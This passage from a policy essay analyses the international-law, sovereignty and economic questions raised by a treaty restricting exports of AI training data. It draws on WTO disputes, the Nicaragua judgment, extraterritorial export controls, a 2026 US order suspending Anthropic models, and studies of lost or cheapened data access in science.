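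The agreement's status is also in dispute. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) explains that adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, which the 67 participants could not get. They instead set up interim arrangements under which the WTO's director-general keeps the official record of ratifications. At a meeting in July 2026, India and Pakistan questioned the legal basis for this, and the United States said the deal was "not a WTO agreement".

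WTO members had agreed since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that this moratorium has lapsed. Although the moratorium never limited export bans, a government that taxed downloads as imports would find it harder to argue that downloads are not goods.

These disputes suggest that a waiver could be hard to get. India and Pakistan blocked or questioned a fairly modest agreement that imposed nothing on them. They would have much stronger reasons to oppose one that let other countries withhold training data from Indian and Pakistani companies.

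### What happens if Canada loses

The WTO cannot force a country to change its laws. If Canada lost and kept the ban, Brazil could ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on Canadian goods. The retaliation should match the harm to Brazil's trade, which would be small for one sale, since 600 tasks would cost between $120,000 and $1.2 million at the prices mentioned earlier. A ban covering many vendors and years of sales could lead to larger retaliation, but probably not enough to change the policy of a government that feared an AI catastrophe.

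Appeals are a bigger obstacle. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear new cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked appointments. A losing country can appeal anyway, which prevents members from adopting the panel's report and leaves the case unresolved. The United States did this in February 2026 after losing the dispute over clean energy credits. Brazil has called on members to stop making these "appeals into the void".

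Brazil could get a final ruling against Canada even if Canada appealed, because both have joined an interim arrangement, along with China, the European Union and others, under which arbitrators hear appeals between members. The United States has stayed out of the arrangement, so if American officials blocked the same sale and appealed, Brazil could not get a final ruling.

Brazil might still retaliate, because a law it passed in 2022 lets the government do so after it wins before a panel and the other country appeals to the empty Appellate Body. But many smaller countries would hesitate to start a tariff fight with the United States. In practice, the legality of a data ban would matter more for Canada than for the United States, even though American vendors sell most of the data.

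### Aaronson's case against AI nationalism

Aaronson (2025) argues in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that officials who limit another country's access to data, chips or capital may slow that country's AI industry, but could also violate international norms of non-discrimination. She calls such policies "AI nationalism". In her view, the United States has gone furthest, by restricting China's access to all three. She cannot think of another case in which one country denied a rival so many components of a product.

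She compares these policies to the "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies of the Great Depression, when governments tried to protect jobs at home with tariffs and cheap currencies at other countries' expense. The comparison does not fit every rule that affects data. She notes that privacy laws can distort trade unintentionally, and that data-sharing programmes are harmless if foreigners can take part. She objects most to restrictions meant to hold a competitor back.

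Aaronson also doubts that such restrictions work, since a rival can combine data it has bought, collected or stolen elsewhere. She would instead protect personal data by forbidding companies to sell it for purposes they did not state when they collected it. This rule would protect people wherever the buyer was, but it would not help with a simulated insurance office, where nobody's privacy is at stake.

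She says only that withholding AI inputs "could" breach trade rules. She acknowledges that trade agreements make exceptions for privacy and national security, but does not work through the individual articles. Her suspicion is well founded for goods, because the GATT forbids most export restrictions and unequal treatment of buyers. The GATS, however, may not protect buyers of downloads at all, so a ban could violate the norm of equal treatment without breaching the agreement.

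The strongest reply is that a treaty open to every country on the same terms differs from one country's attempt to beat another. The parties would withhold data from labs that refused safety limits their own labs had to obey. An outside state could regain access by joining or adopting equivalent rules. In the dispute over American limits on shrimp imports, the Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the United States had discriminated unjustifiably by requiring exporters to copy its rules for protecting sea turtles. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that recognised other comparably effective programmes, after the United States had seriously tried to negotiate.

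This reply holds only if the treaty really limits its own members. If members banned data exports but let their own companies train whatever they liked, they would be practising the AI nationalism Aaronson describes, as a group. The same would be true if joining required expensive inspectors and laboratories that poorer countries couldn't afford. Aaronson warns that AI nationalism could alienate developing countries, which already have to pay foreign companies for AI services.

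She also points out that the United States restricts AI inputs for China but not for Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, although all three are authoritarian. That inconsistency could weaken the legal defence as well as trust, since panels look for this kind of unexplained difference between countries. Canada would have a stronger defence if it judged the company in São Paulo by the company's own safety practices and willingness to accept audits. But the treaty would then put less pressure on Brazil's government to join, because Brazilian companies could buy the data even if Brazil stayed out.

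## What the controls would mean for sovereignty

If Canada stopped the Toronto vendor from selling its simulated office to São Paulo, both governments could say they were defending their sovereignty. Canada would mean its right to decide what leaves the country, and Brazil would mean its right to set its own AI policy without outside pressure. People use the word for at least four different claims, and a data ban raises all of them:

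1. A state may decide what leaves its territory.
2. A treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it.
3. A state makes the rules for what people do inside its borders.
4. People and states keep some say over data that came from them.

### Control over exports

Apart from trade commitments, international law leaves governments nearly free to stop exports. A government that joins the treaty uses this freedom and gives up some of it. Courts have long accepted that states can limit their own freedom by treaty. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal, which the Treaty of Versailles had opened to foreign ships. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923, reasoning that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes a binding promise, even one that limits what it can do on its own territory.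 That is still the standard legal view, although Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of invasion.

Governments will care more about who makes the later decisions. During the Cold War, a Western group called COCOM restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's request to ship a listed item. The founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement dropped that veto in the 1990s, so each member now decides for itself which exports to license.

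The illustrative clause discussed earlier falls between the two. Canada would still grant or refuse each licence, but it could not exempt Switzerland from licensing unless two-thirds of the parties agreed. The yearly review might also widen the definition of made-to-order training data against Canada's wishes. The Montreal Protocol has a sensible way to limit this kind of risk. A two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and its decision binds the countries that voted against it, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which any country can decline to ratify.

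An AI treaty could similarly let a majority update the technical description of a training environment but require each member's consent to add a new category, such as medical records. Adding a category would then take years, which is a problem when training methods change in months. The United States would probably still insist on the consent requirement, because it has the most exports to lose and its courts would not enforce a ban that violated the First Amendment.

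### Rules a state has not accepted

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 adds that an outside state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend the treaty to create it and the state expressly accepts it in writing. If Brazil were outside the treaty, a clause requiring it to regulate its AI labs would therefore not bind it without its written acceptance.

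The data ban is different because it binds only the parties to the treaty. Brazil would have the same legal duties as before. It would lose a supplier, but states generally have no right to another state's exports unless a trade agreement or another commitment provides one.

The parties can give an outside state a right more easily than they can impose an obligation on it, because Article 36 of the convention presumes that the state agrees to the right unless it indicates otherwise. Switzerland might argue that its equivalence finding gave it a right to buy data. If the parties had meant that right to be irrevocable, Article 37 would then prevent them from withdrawing it without Swiss consent. Drafters could avoid the argument by saying in the treaty that the parties may revoke any finding.

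Brazil could object that, if a benefit matters enough, threatening to withhold it may work as well as giving an order. International law addresses this through the principle of *non-intervention*, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters that each state may decide for itself, such as its political system and foreign policy.

### Economic pressure and the Nicaragua judgment

The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice (1986) decided after the United States had armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua and mined Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua also complained about economic pressure. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90%, and banned trade with Nicaragua in May 1985.

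The court found that supporting the contras was unlawful intervention, because the United States meant to coerce Nicaragua over matters Nicaragua was free to decide. It dealt with the economic measures in one sentence, saying it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of the non-intervention principle. A ban on selling one kind of data is far milder than a full trade embargo, so Brazil would probably lose if it relied on non-intervention alone.

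The embargo was still unlawful because it breached a commercial treaty the two countries had signed in 1956. The judges reached that finding by twelve votes to three, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*. An outside state with a trade agreement should therefore rely on that agreement before it appeals to sovereignty.

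Critics of the judgment point out that the court gave no reasons for its sentence on economic pressure. A 1970 declaration of the UN General Assembly says that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Elsewhere in the judgment, the court treated that declaration as evidence of the law. A poor country that loses its main export market may also have less real choice than one that suffers a border raid.

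Many governments seem to share the critics' view, at least when they are the target. In October 2024, 187 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for an end to the American embargo on Cuba, and only the United States and Israel voted against. Some of the 187 probably objected more to American penalties on foreign companies than to the embargo itself. A 2023 law lets the European Union retaliate when another country restricts trade or investment to force a change in European policy. If the EU joined an AI treaty that withheld data until Brazil changed its policy, Brazil could point out that the EU's own law treats similar pressure as grounds for retaliation.

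The critics are right that the judgment leaves the limit unclear. But they would find it hard to show that a data ban is coercive, partly because its effect would be weak. It would probably delay even well-funded labs by only months in some skills. Brazil would have a stronger complaint if the parties also withheld chips and access to AI models, and if ministers said openly that they wanted to make Brazil join. A ban meant only to keep measurements of dangerous viruses from spreading does not require Brazil to change any policy.

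None of this would justify force, such as the sabotage of AI hardware that MIRI's *Tentative Draft* would allow as a last resort. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a treaty cannot remove that protection from states that haven't joined it.

### Following data into other countries

The clause's re-export rule reaches further into other countries than the ban itself does. Suppose the Zurich lab breaks its contract and sells a copy of the simulated office to a company in Geneva that has signed no contract. If Canadian law punished the Geneva company for sending the copy to Brazil, Canada would be regulating what a Swiss company does in Switzerland.

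States can generally regulate conduct on their own territory and by their own citizens and companies. Many also claim power over conduct abroad that seriously affects them or threatens their security. It is much less clear that a country can regulate a product forever because the product once came from there.

The United States does so anyway. Its export rules follow American goods from one foreign country to another. They also cover a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or 10% for the most restricted destinations. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, they can cover goods with no American parts if the manufacturer used certain American technology or equipment. *China's New Export Control Regulations* (Geopolitechs, 2024) credits these rules with stopping the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling advanced chip-making machines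 to Chinese customers.

China wrote its own version into regulations in 2024. Its commerce ministry may require foreign companies to follow Chinese export rules for goods made abroad with certain Chinese materials or technology. Geopolitechs gives the example of a car battery made in Mexico with Chinese graphite.

Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) describes how the ministry applied the idea to rare earths in October 2025. From that December, foreign producers of listed magnets, components and similar items would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the item's value. A $1,000 part would need a licence if it contained $1 of Chinese rare earths, while the usual American rule would require one only if the part contained more than $250 of controlled American content. The ministry also said it would in principle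 refuse licences to military users and to companies at least half owned by firms on its control lists.

That last provision copied an American one. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department had just extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. In November 2025 the two governments agreed to suspend both sets of rules for a year. The rules' design still shows how quickly one country adopts another's method.

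Neither threshold would work for data. A thousand expert examples written in Canada might greatly improve a model yet make up far less than 0.1% of its training data. A rule with no threshold would let Canada claim control over models around the world if they were trained on even one Canadian file. A threshold based on percentage of value would also fail, because nobody can say how much of a model's price comes from a particular dataset.

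Canada would be safer controlling only the data, not the models trained on it. If a buyer broke its re-export promise, Canada could stop supplying it and ask the Swiss government to act against the company in Geneva. Some copies would remain beyond Canada's reach, but this approach would avoid most of the conflict over jurisdiction.

### Blocking laws and the countries in between

A country that objects to foreign rules can pass a *blocking law*, which forbids companies on its territory to obey them. The EU's 1996 law covers certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It also stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those sanctions and lets companies sue for losses the sanctions cause. China adopted rules in 2021 that let its commerce ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified.

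European governments had a similar dispute with the United States in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The restrictions covered American companies' foreign subsidiaries and European firms that used American designs. The British and French governments ordered companies to deliver. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to supply a French customer with equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The court found no basis in international law for applying the American rules to that sale. The administration lifted the restrictions within months.

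Blocking laws have been less effective when a company would lose its American business by obeying them. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, most large European companies left Iran despite the EU's blocking law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may have to prove that obeying American sanctions was not its reason for ending a contract. The court also let judges consider whether forcing the company to continue would harm it disproportionately.

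The Zurich lab could end up in the same position. Suppose Brazil passes a law that fines any company operating there if it refuses a Brazilian customer because of the AI treaty, and the lab has an office in São Paulo. The Toronto vendor can sue the lab if it shares the 600 insurance tasks with a Brazilian customer, and Brazil can fine the lab if it refuses. If the lab also holds Chinese data under a contract that forbids sharing with American military suppliers, it might need separate teams and servers for the two collections.

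Large companies can pay for that, but a small lab might decide to avoid one side entirely. Switzerland would then lose some of its independence in practice, even though no one had ordered it to do anything. The treaty could excuse companies that a blocking law prevents from complying, but that would give outside states an incentive to pass such laws. It would be better to require the governments to consult each other before either punishes the company.

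### Data that came from an outside state

In the examples so far, the data has belonged to the exporter. Suppose instead that Brazil's health ministry sent 40,000 chest scans to a company in Toronto before the treaty existed, and the company paid radiologists to annotate them for AI training. Brazil now wants the scans and annotations back to build a general-purpose medical assistant, but Canadian officials refuse an export licence.

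The illustrative clause restricts only made-to-order training data so, oddly, the company may return the original scans to Brazil but not the annotated ones. If Brazil has kept its own copies, the originals are no use to it, and it still lacks the radiologists' annotations, which somebody in Canada paid for.

The patients have the clearest legal claims. Under the EU's privacy law, for example, a person of any nationality can ask a European company for a copy of their personal data. But each patient can get only their own scan, not the collection, and this right no longer helps once the company has removed everything that links the scan to them.

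States have a strong claim to their own government papers. In 2013 Australian agents seized documents from a lawyer advising Timor-Leste in a dispute with Australia. The International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep them sealed, and Australia returned them in 2015. No comparable general rule covers data about a country's people.

The Convention on Biological Diversity recognises each state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources. The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement under the convention, lets states set conditions before foreigners use those resources. Governments could not agree to treat genetic sequence data the same way. Instead, they set up the Cali Fund, which opened in 2025 and asks for voluntary contributions from companies that profit from such data.

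Communities have sometimes done better by bargaining or by keeping their data. Members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe, gave blood to Arizona State University in the 1990s for diabetes research. They later learned that researchers had also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry. In a 2010 settlement, the university paid $700,000 and returned the samples. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media built its own speech recognition from recordings of Māori speakers and has refused to give the recordings to large technology companies.

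A treaty that kept a community from recovering recordings of its own language would be very hard to justify. The drafters could add a *right of return*, which would bar parties from blocking the return of data to the people, community or state that supplied it. The right would have to cover only the data they supplied, because otherwise a lab in São Paulo could send a vendor rough notes, have experts turn them into training tasks, and claim the tasks under the right of return.

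If the right covered only original data, the Brazilian health ministry would not get its annotations. Canada could still license them for a model that only reads scans, since such a model adds little to the general risk from AI. It could also let the ministry train models on them under supervision in Toronto. But if Canada used Brazilian patients' data to build products and refused Brazil any benefit, other countries outside the treaty would have good reason to stop sharing their data.

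### The June 2026 order

For most countries, losing access to a finished AI model would matter more than losing training data. The United States showed this in June 2026 with an order to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a general-use version of its more restricted Mythos 5 model, with added safeguards.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign citizen, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users in time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June officials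 let selected organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June they lifted the controls on both models.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The immediate trigger was reportedly a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed its ability to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, and that other public models could do the same things.

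The procedure was worse than the reasoning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order and that a requirement covering every foreigner in the world had no precedent. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none needed to.

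The legal basis was also new. Lawyers had long understood from three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that using American software over the internet was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order departed from this view while Congress was still considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued to overturn the order.

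European politicians across the spectrum called it a "kill switch". Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it was not aimed at Europe. Americans lost access to the models too, and the government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them for everyone. He thinks officials restricted access by nationality because export control was the only legal tool they could use immediately. But he still considers nationality a poor test of danger, because the restriction shut out French and British security teams and did nothing about American criminals.

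His account of the motive is persuasive, but a dependent country has a problem whatever the motive was. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude that the producing state can withdraw a frontier model within days, without published criteria, even from allies. They compare this with satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that the United States might deny its GPS signal in a crisis led Europe to build Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

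The practical damage in June was small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) observed that other American models were still available, open models were only months behind, and few European public services relied on Anthropic's best models. A longer and wider cut-off would have been much more serious, particularly for hospitals and banks that use such models to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do.

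A data ban could not cut off access in the same way, because outside labs would keep the data and models they already had. Data controls alone would therefore threaten other countries' independence less than the June order did. That difference would shrink if the parties also restricted access to their chatbots to prevent distillation, because a strict rule would affect every school and business that uses them in an outside state.

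### The objection to technology denial

Developing countries have complained for decades about being denied technology. Several objected that members of the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, still restricted chemical exports to countries that had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted inspections. An AI treaty would invite the same complaint if some members kept national bans on sending data to other members. Governments would have less reason to join if membership did not bring reliable access to the data.

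They can also point to the January 2025 American rule on chips, later abandoned, which sorted countries into three tiers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's stated aim for the middle tier, which included much of eastern Europe, as keeping those countries "at least a generation behind the frontier". A government that knows this will find it hard to believe that new controls are only about safety.

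Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes this argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox* about models whose weights anyone can download. Few countries have enough chips to train a leading model, so downloading one and adapting it is often the best way to gain some control. He cites research that found public cloud centres offering AI chips in only 30 countries. If richer states restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to smuggled chips, foreign clouds and unapproved tools, where regulators see less.

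His argument applies less well to training data, because most countries without chips could not use a large dataset anyway. It applies better to data for adapting a model, because adapting one takes little computing power. A few thousand good examples in Yoruba or Quechua could help a local developer a great deal, and withholding them under a treaty would not make the world safer.

Governments with some AI industry of their own would lose most. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that such states must either adopt American or Chinese systems and become dependent, or hold back and become weak. It proposes that they build a frontier model together. The partners would share the cost of cleaning data and hiring experts to label it, since that is the expensive part and most other training data is public. States outside the treaty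 could respond to a data ban in the same way.

The best reply to these objections is that some AI risks cross borders. States accept limits on what they do at home when it would harm their neighbours. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm foreign countries. If a lab in São Paulo could cause a disaster in Toronto, Canadians have an interest in what the lab builds.

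As with the health exception in trade law, the reply is much stronger for virus data than for insurance tasks. It also applies to the treaty's parties. They are likely to have the most advanced labs, so a lab in Toronto is at least as able to cause a disaster in São Paulo as a lab in São Paulo is to cause one in Toronto. Brazil would have no vote on the rules meant to prevent the disaster in São Paulo.

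### Sharing benefits

The parties could give outside states something in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines *benefit sharing* as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. It distinguishes three ways for rich countries to do this. They can share the resources for building AI, such as data and chips, access to finished systems, or the money from AI.

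A treaty that withholds training data has mostly ruled out the first way for its general-purpose models. It could still share data for narrower uses, such as crop diseases or speech recognition in neglected languages. Access to finished systems would benefit most people more, since a clinic in Mozambique needs a working medical assistant more than 600 training tasks. But the country would then depend on a supplier that could withdraw that access. Money is the only one of the three that a country can save and spend on its own priorities.

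Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to press weaker ones into policies against their interests. Tying benefits to safety rules could reduce risks for everyone, but powerful states would apply pressure through the same kind of condition. A country that wants to make its own technological choices may be better off without benefits than with ones it cannot rely on.

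The treaty could deal with part of this by putting the benefits in its text, with published criteria and at least a year's notice before anyone withdraws them. Basic help with health, education and languages could go to every developing country, whether or not it joined, and only the advanced benefits would depend on safety rules. This would weaken the pressure to join only slightly, because a data ban puts little pressure on countries without large AI labs.

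Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiating guarantees of access, though they note that such guarantees are never fully credible. Dependent countries would be wise to keep alternatives, such as open models running on their own computers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that fear of losing American models may push countries towards Chinese ones. Those countries would then depend on China instead, especially if Beijing also limited what its companies release.

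### Information and science across borders

Individuals, as well as states, have claims under international law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". Governments may restrict this freedom only by law, and only when necessary for aims such as national security or public health. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and parties to that covenant undertake to respect the freedom of research. The United States has ratified the first covenant but not the second.

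A company in São Paulo would struggle to use these rights against Canada, because the covenant on civil and political rights protects individuals and mainly obliges each state towards those on its territory or under its jurisdiction. The Toronto vendor's employees are in a better position, because their own government is stopping them from sending what they wrote. European human rights law is somewhat more generous to companies. In 1990 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the freedom of expression of a company, Autronic, by refusing to let it receive Soviet television by satellite. But Autronic was complaining about its own government and was not asking the Soviet Union to supply the programme.

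Scientific exchange deserves the most protection. In 2003 the US Treasury told the IEEE, an engineering society, that it needed a licence to edit papers by authors in Iran. The Treasury reversed its position in 2004 after publishers protested. An AI treaty could cause a similar problem if a Canadian scientist needed permission to correct a Brazilian colleague's training examples. The exemption for published data would not help, because scientists share unfinished work long before they publish it.

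The illustrative clause's research exemption would protect the university in Rio de Janeiro testing insurance agents for bias, but not a public university training an open general-purpose model in Portuguese, even though that is also science and might be more useful to Brazilians. Canada could lawfully refuse the second university a licence if it had a specific safety reason, but it should at least give the university that reason in writing and allow it to appeal.

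Human rights law would apply most clearly to foreigners already living in a member state. A Brazilian researcher at a Toronto lab has the same freedom of expression there as her Canadian colleagues. A deemed export rule like the American one could still shut her out, as the June order shut out Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks. The parties could avoid this by controlling where the data goes and checking everyone who handles the most dangerous files, whatever their nationality.

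## What the controls would cost, and who would pay

A Toronto lab that shut a Brazilian researcher out of its data would lose part of her work, and the data ban as a whole would cause much larger losses. The Toronto vendor would lose its sale to São Paulo and pay lawyers to check its other foreign customers. The Brazilian company would pay someone else to build the simulated insurance office again. Scientists could lose a dataset halfway through a project. AI models would probably get worse for people whose languages or diseases appear mostly in data from the other side of the ban. If Brazil responded with its own ban, Canadian developers would lose Brazilian data.

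No treaty like this one exists, so nobody has measured these costs. Economists have modelled far broader limits on data. They have also studied what happened to science when a war cut off access to foreign research and when the American government made satellite images cheaper. A more direct test began in 2025, when the United States closed medical databases to six countries.

### Economic models of data restrictions

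The most detailed estimates are in *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint report by the WTO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. It uses a model of the world economy in which companies and consumers in each region respond to price changes. The model takes three effects of data rules as inputs: restrictions make exporting more expensive, safeguards such as privacy protections make customers more willing to buy, and local storage rules make companies spend more on managing data.

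The economists used trade statistics to estimate the first effect. They estimated that moving from a system of safeguards to case-by-case permission adds about 12% to the cost of exporting data and information services, but less than 2% for computer equipment. For the other two effects, they relied heavily on a 2022 questionnaire that 85 firms completed. Firms that gave figures expected safeguards to raise their data management costs by about 10% and their sales by about 13%. Around a third of respondents said they didn't know.

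| Scenario | Change in world exports | Change in world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| No country regulates data flows | −2.12% | −0.91% |
| Every country allows data flows with safeguards | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| Two rival blocs restrict data flows to each other | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| Every country restricts data flows to all others | −8.45% | −4.53% |
| Every country keeps data at home in finance, telecoms and IT services | −0.95% | −0.56% |
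| Every country keeps data at home in all sectors | −8.49% | −4.63% |

World output falls in the first scenario because customers lose trust in companies that face no limits on how they use customer data. That result depends on what 85 firms guessed about their own sales, so reporting it to two decimal places makes it look much more certain than it is.

The two-bloc scenario most resembles a treaty that divides the world into parties and outsiders. Countries in each bloc require special permission for data going to the other bloc and keep their other rules unchanged. High-income countries lose about 0.9% of GDP and upper-middle-income countries 1.2%. Lower-middle-income countries gain 0.2%, because many of them belong to neither bloc and can trade with both.

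An outside state with its own data vendors could gain from the treaty in a similar way. Vendors in India could keep selling to labs in member states, since the ban would cover only members' exports. They could also take on the outside customers that American vendors had to drop.

We can infer very little from the sizes of these losses about what a ban on made-to-order data would cost. World output is over $110 trillion a year, so a loss of 0.94% is about $1 trillion, roughly 2,000 times what the largest Chinese labs reportedly spend with American data companies. Broad restrictions are expensive in the model because they interfere with ordinary business, such as a bank processing a foreign payment or an airline sharing maintenance records. A ban on selling practice environments would not affect these activities. It would also have little effect on the trust of consumers, who never see these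 environments.

The comparison between scenarios is more useful. Keeping data at home in every sector costs just over eight times as much as doing so in three sectors (the report rounds this up to "nearly nine"). Even the three-sector rule covers whole industries, so it is much broader than a ban on made-to-order data. A treaty could become far more expensive if its definition of AI-related data grew over the years.

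OECD/WTO also cite a 2023 paper by the economists Sun and Trefler, which found that adopting AI raised a digital service's number of foreign users tenfold, but that the effect was half as large where the users' country strongly restricted data flows. Those restrictions keep data from the company selling the AI, so the finding is relevant to what members could lose if outside states retaliated.

The economists acknowledge that all these results come from hypothetical scenarios in a model calibrated to the world economy of 2017. They also note that the model leaves out the advantages of large scale, which some governments give as their reason for restricting data. The model therefore cannot show whether a ban would help outside vendors grow into serious competitors.

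### When scientists lost access to foreign research

When the First World War began, scientists in Britain, France and later the United States lost contact with colleagues in Germany and its allies. Foreign journals arrived late or not at all, and organisers cancelled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the split by boycotting the other side. Both sides had a lot to lose from this separation. German scientists had won more than 40% of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry.

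*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the damage using articles from 160 leading journals and lists of the world's university scientists. The share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's prewar research did not drop the same way, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the new work and weren't simply refusing to cite it.

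The researchers then compared scientists in the same country who had relied on different sources before the war. In the United States, biochemists had relied on the best research from the other camp, while biologists had relied more on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists.

War could have caused such a gap in other ways, so Iaria and colleagues checked several. They searched more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at unusual rates. The gap remained when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

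Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of foreign research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. If training data works similarly, that is another reason to limit a ban to the newest and hardest tasks.

But the 30% figure is far too high for a narrow data ban. The wartime split stopped papers, letters and visits for years, whereas a treaty with a public-domain exclusion would not restrict published research. The study is more worrying for the treaty's members than for outsiders, because the American biochemists were on the side that organised the boycott. The estimate combines the effects of the war and the boycott, so it doesn't isolate the loss caused by the boycott.

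### When satellite images became cheaper

We can learn as much about the effects of restricting data from cases where access became easier as from cases where it was lost. NASA's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the American government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and forbade buyers to share. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study needed about six images, so its data bill fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had the images.

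Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, compared parts of the world that had many usable images with parts that had few because of clouds and technical faults. Cheaper access should help most where there were plenty of images to buy, so this comparison helps separate its effect from the general growth of science in the 1990s. They estimate that after 1995 the number of papers about well-covered areas roughly tripled relative to poorly covered ones, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. Both increases started from a low base, since the average area, about 115 miles across, had only 0.15 papers a year.

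Much of the growth came from scientists in poorer countries and at lower-ranked universities. First-time Landsat users introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for established users, and tended to work closer to home. One researcher in China used the images to study a freshwater snail that spreads disease in Sichuan, a subject Western scientists might never have chosen.

The study covers a single dataset with few substitutes, and the barrier was price, not nationality. Nobody can retake satellite images from 1985, but another developer could build a similar simulated office. Still, the study suggests how a treaty's research exemption could fail. If an outside scientist needs $10,000 of legal help to use the exemption, it will mostly serve well-funded universities. Officials would have trouble noticing the loss because the missing studies would never have been started.

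### The NIH restrictions

On 2 April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, gave two days' notice that it was closing its controlled-access databases to institutions in the Data Security Program's six countries of concern, which include China and Cuba. These databases hold sensitive records, such as patients' genomes, that scientists need permission to use. The notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), called the change a "technical update".

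NIH cited the executive order behind the Data Security Program but went further than the programme required. The Justice Department had written its rule for commercial deals and explained in January 2025 that an American researcher could still share data with a colleague in one of the six countries if neither paid the other. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that NIH also ended projects already under way. University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred from NIH* (2025) reports that the ban covered 21 databases, including ones on genetic variation and brain disease, and halted projects that merely included collaborators in the six countries.

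So far there is better evidence of how much Chinese researchers used the data than of what they lost. One of the closed databases, SEER, records cancer cases in the United States. Fierce Biotech cites a count of 1,566 papers that researchers in mainland China published with it between 1999 and August 2020, including 459 in 2019. At the 2019 rate, China might lose several hundred cancer papers a year if researchers had no substitute. The actual loss would be smaller because some will turn to Chinese records. The count also doesn't measure how many of the papers mattered to patients.

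*Redefining Medical Publishing in the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes the ban as a hard blow to Chinese biomedical research and reports that Chinese users made about 15% of visits to an NIH centre's databases between 1989 and 2017. That share overstates how exposed Chinese research is to the ban, because it includes visits to databases that are open to everyone. A proper measurement would use Iaria and colleagues' method to compare Chinese scientists who had relied on NIH data with similar scientists who had used Chinese data. It would take some years, because effects on published papers appear slowly.

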